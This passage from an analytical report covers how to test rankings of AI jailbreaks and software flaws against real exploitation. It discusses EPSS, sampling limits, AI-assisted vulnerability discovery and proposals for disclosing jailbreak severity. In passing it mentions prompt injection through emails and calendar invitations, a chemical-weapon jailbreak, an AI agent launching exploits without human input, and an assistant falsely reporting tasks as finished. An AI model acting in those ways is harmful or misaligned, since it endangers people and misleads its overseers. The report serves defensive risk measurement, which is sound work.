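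With fewer events, a test can show higher coverage but give weaker evidence that the ranking works. If attackers had exploited only three failures, two of them in the top 40, coverage would be 67%, but a random choice of 40 failures would do at least that well about 10% of the time.

The date on which the scores are frozen also affects the test result. When Martinuz and Ceravolo froze the CVSS and EPSS scores of 2025 flaws 30 days after publication, they had 40 later KEV listings to test the scores against. When they froze the scores after seven days, they had 60, partly because CISA had listed some flaws between day 7 and day 30. A team whose failures attract attackers within days should therefore freeze its ranking early.

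The source of the scores mattered even more. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used only CVSS scores from the NVD, the number of exploited flaws that CVSS found fell from five to one for 2025 and from four to zero for early 2026. A team should therefore record who assigned each score. It should also write down the test's rules before looking at the outcomes, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did for early 2026. Their specification is dated a few days before they downloaded the final data.

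If the ranking includes probabilities, the team should also check their calibration. Suppose the team gives each of 50 failures a 10% chance of exploitation. If those forecasts are right and the failures are independent, attackers will exploit five on average, but the number will fall between two and nine in 94% of tests. A result of five would not rule out a true probability of 5% or 20%. Combining results from several periods helps, provided the product has not changed too much between them.

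Estimates of frequent harms are easier to test. The bank in the earlier example estimated that its assistant would report five unfinished tasks as finished each year. If the bank counts 11 in one year, its estimate is probably too low, since a true average of five a year would produce 11 or more independent cases in only 1.4% of years.

The bank cannot use this method to test its estimate for catastrophic help with a weapon, because it expects only one case in 1,000 years. But it can test parts of the estimate, such as how many people ask about weapons, how many get past the filter, and how accurate the answers are.

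### What a sample without harm can show

Many teams will find no harmful cases at all. Suppose a team reads 3,000 randomly sampled sessions and finds no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The team can set that chance to 5% and solve for p to get an upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

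On a service with a million sessions a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful sessions. To bring the limit down to ten a month, the team would have to read 300,000 sessions without finding any harm. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful sessions, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. It is also higher if the sessions come from a few customers who all use the product in the same way.

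The limit does not hold if the sample contains no attackers. A month of trials among a company's own staff is weak evidence of what strangers will do after launch, and so is a sample from the weeks before someone posted a jailbreak online.

Even a sample from the right period may contain no attacks. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 3,000 sessions has a 74% chance of including none. The team would learn that attacks are uncommon, but not how often they succeed. Attacks could also become common the following week if one person used a script to automate them.

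Random samples of sessions are better suited to misaligned behaviour than to attacks, because ordinary use triggers misaligned behaviour. For attacks, the team should also separately sample suspicious sessions, such as those with many refusals, and run its own test attacks.

### How a ranking changes what it measures

Unlike a weather forecast, a ranking can change the events it predicts, because the team acts on it and attackers react.

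Repairs can make a good ranking look bad. Suppose the team with 200 failures repairs its top 40 in January, and attackers exploit only one of the six before the repair, along with the four lower on the list. Measured coverage is then one out of five, or 20%, which is what a random choice would achieve, and measured efficiency is 2.5%. But the ranking is as good as before, and the repairs prevented five exploitations.

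This is visible in the data when people keep trying the repaired failures but no longer succeed. The team should log blocked attempts and count them in the back-test. EPSS mostly avoids the problem because it counts failed attempts too.

If a company publishes the details of its top-ranked failures and attackers copy them, the ranking will look more predictive than it was. Attempts will jump after the publication date, and many will reuse the published wording. The timing alone is weak evidence, since companies sometimes publish a failure because attacks have already begun. To estimate the effect of publication, the team can compare published failures with unpublished ones that had similar scores.

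**Displacement** happens when attackers move to failures the team hasn't repaired. Suppose attacks through hidden text in emails fall from 100 a month to 10 after a repair, while attacks through calendar invitations rise from 5 to 80. The repair looks 90% effective if the team counts only email attacks, but total attacks have fallen by 14%, from 105 to 90. If the same accounts or internet addresses appear in both kinds of attack, displacement is the likely explanation. If calendar attacks rise and email attacks don't fall, the attackers are probably new.

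An experiment could separate these effects from errors in the ranking. The team would pair similar failures and choose at random which one in each pair to repair first. This is acceptable only for failures that do little harm.

### Software exploitation in 2026

A ranking can also become outdated as attackers change their methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines software flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. It concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find.

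Greig reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that only 0.23% of them came under attack. But attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

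Zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, rose from 8 a month to 11. Subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves those that were already public, which rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out from patches what they fix, but the increase could also be because attackers had many more public flaws to choose from. Growth in zero-days may be catching up, since there were 22 in August alone.

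There is more direct evidence that attackers use AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit that the company believes was the first it had seen developed with AI. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, in November, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant described an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input.

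Defenders use AI to find flaws too. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers directing their AI agents at important systems. One group attacked one such flaw, CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days.

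That case does not seem typical. VulnCheck found 1,061 flaws that people had credited to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. That is close to its 1.4% for all flaws in the first half of 2026, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Attackers had exploited one of 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Google's and VulnCheck's findings are compatible, because AI-discovered flaws can be more severe without being more likely to be attacked. Both findings are early, since many of the flaws are only months old. Google also warns that public records undercount AI discoveries, partly because cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE.

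### What this means for models trained on older data

The most immediate problem is calibration. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's count of published CVEs grew by 45% and its count of newly exploited ones by 10%. Suppose the number of unexploited flaws of a certain kind doubles while the number of exploited ones stays the same. The odds of exploitation halve, so a model trained on the older data would still forecast 10% when the true figure had fallen to 5.3%. The model might still rank the flaws correctly, but anyone using its probabilities to calculate expected loss would overestimate that loss.

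The link between some model inputs and exploitation may also have changed. The phrase "code execution" was one of the strongest influences on EPSS version 3. If AI now finds many code execution flaws that attackers ignore, an older model will rank too many of them highly.

Public exploit code is also becoming a less reliable warning. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-generated exploits are now common for high-profile flaws. However, when VulnCheck's team rejects a GitHub repository, it is usually because the repository contains no exploit code.

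The evidence on whether exploitation is getting faster is mixed. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days was about 200, close to the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. A monthly forecast may therefore still be useful, although it needs daily updates to catch cases like BeyondTrust.

In 2019 Jacobs and colleagues, who developed EPSS, predicted that the model's performance would decay and that it would need retraining. For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues tried training on six months to three years of data and found no dramatic differences, so a team can discard old records without losing much. Empirical Security refined the calibration of version 5.

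Estimates of the time, skill and money an attack requires are likely to become outdated first. A team that ranked a failure low because exploiting it took an expert a month should check whether an AI agent can now do the work in a day.

### Who assigns the scores

The developer often rates a jailbreak's severity, decides when to fix it and holds the records of misuse. In that case, outsiders cannot test whether the developer's ranking was any good.

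Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the research programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that developers have reasons to understate severity. A serious jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises its safeguards, and a written record of the jailbreak might help someone sue the company. They report that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, faces disputes over severity and gets no guarantee that a company will act on its findings. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

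Under one proposal, each developer would publish a grading guide detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in published statistics. Confidentiality agreements would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period.

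For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

Developers have some good reasons to keep their discretion. Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed would give it to attackers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this as a reason for temporary secrecy. Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Developers can also see how often a technique appears in their logs and how many harmless requests a fix would block, information a clearinghouse might not have.

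Outside researchers have a stake in the scores too, since a higher severity score can bring them a larger payment or more attention. It would be sensible for an independent assessor to score severity and the developer to estimate exploitability from its logs, with both recording their estimates before the outcome is known. The proposed statistics would be much more useful for back-testing if they included these dated scores and any later exploitation.

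### When to rank again

Some changes are gradual, so a team should review its whole ranking on a regular schedule, perhaps every three months. Five kinds of event should prompt a new ranking straight away:

| Event | What to estimate again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a technique | The attacker's cost and the number of attackers | A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours appears on a forum |
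| The product gains a tool or permission | The harm of each event and what attackers gain | An assistant that could only read email can now send files |
| A stronger model appears | Success rates, misbehaviour rates and capability gain | The deployer upgrades its model, or a rival releases one that does the same harmful task |
| The users change | Who can attack, and how often risky situations arise | A tool for 40 employees opens to the public |
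| Someone confirms the first exploitation | The likelihood of this failure and its close relatives | Logs show that a hidden instruction sent out a customer's files |

One confirmed exploitation can greatly change an estimate of how often a failure causes harm. Suppose a team thinks the rate is equally likely to be once a year or once every ten years. If the first confirmed case occurs within a month, the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to about 90%.

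However, a report of exploitation may not identify which failure was exploited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A developer could not tell from these reports which jailbreak to move up its list, but it should raise its estimate of how many dangerous people are attempting jailbreaks and search its logs for the techniques they use.
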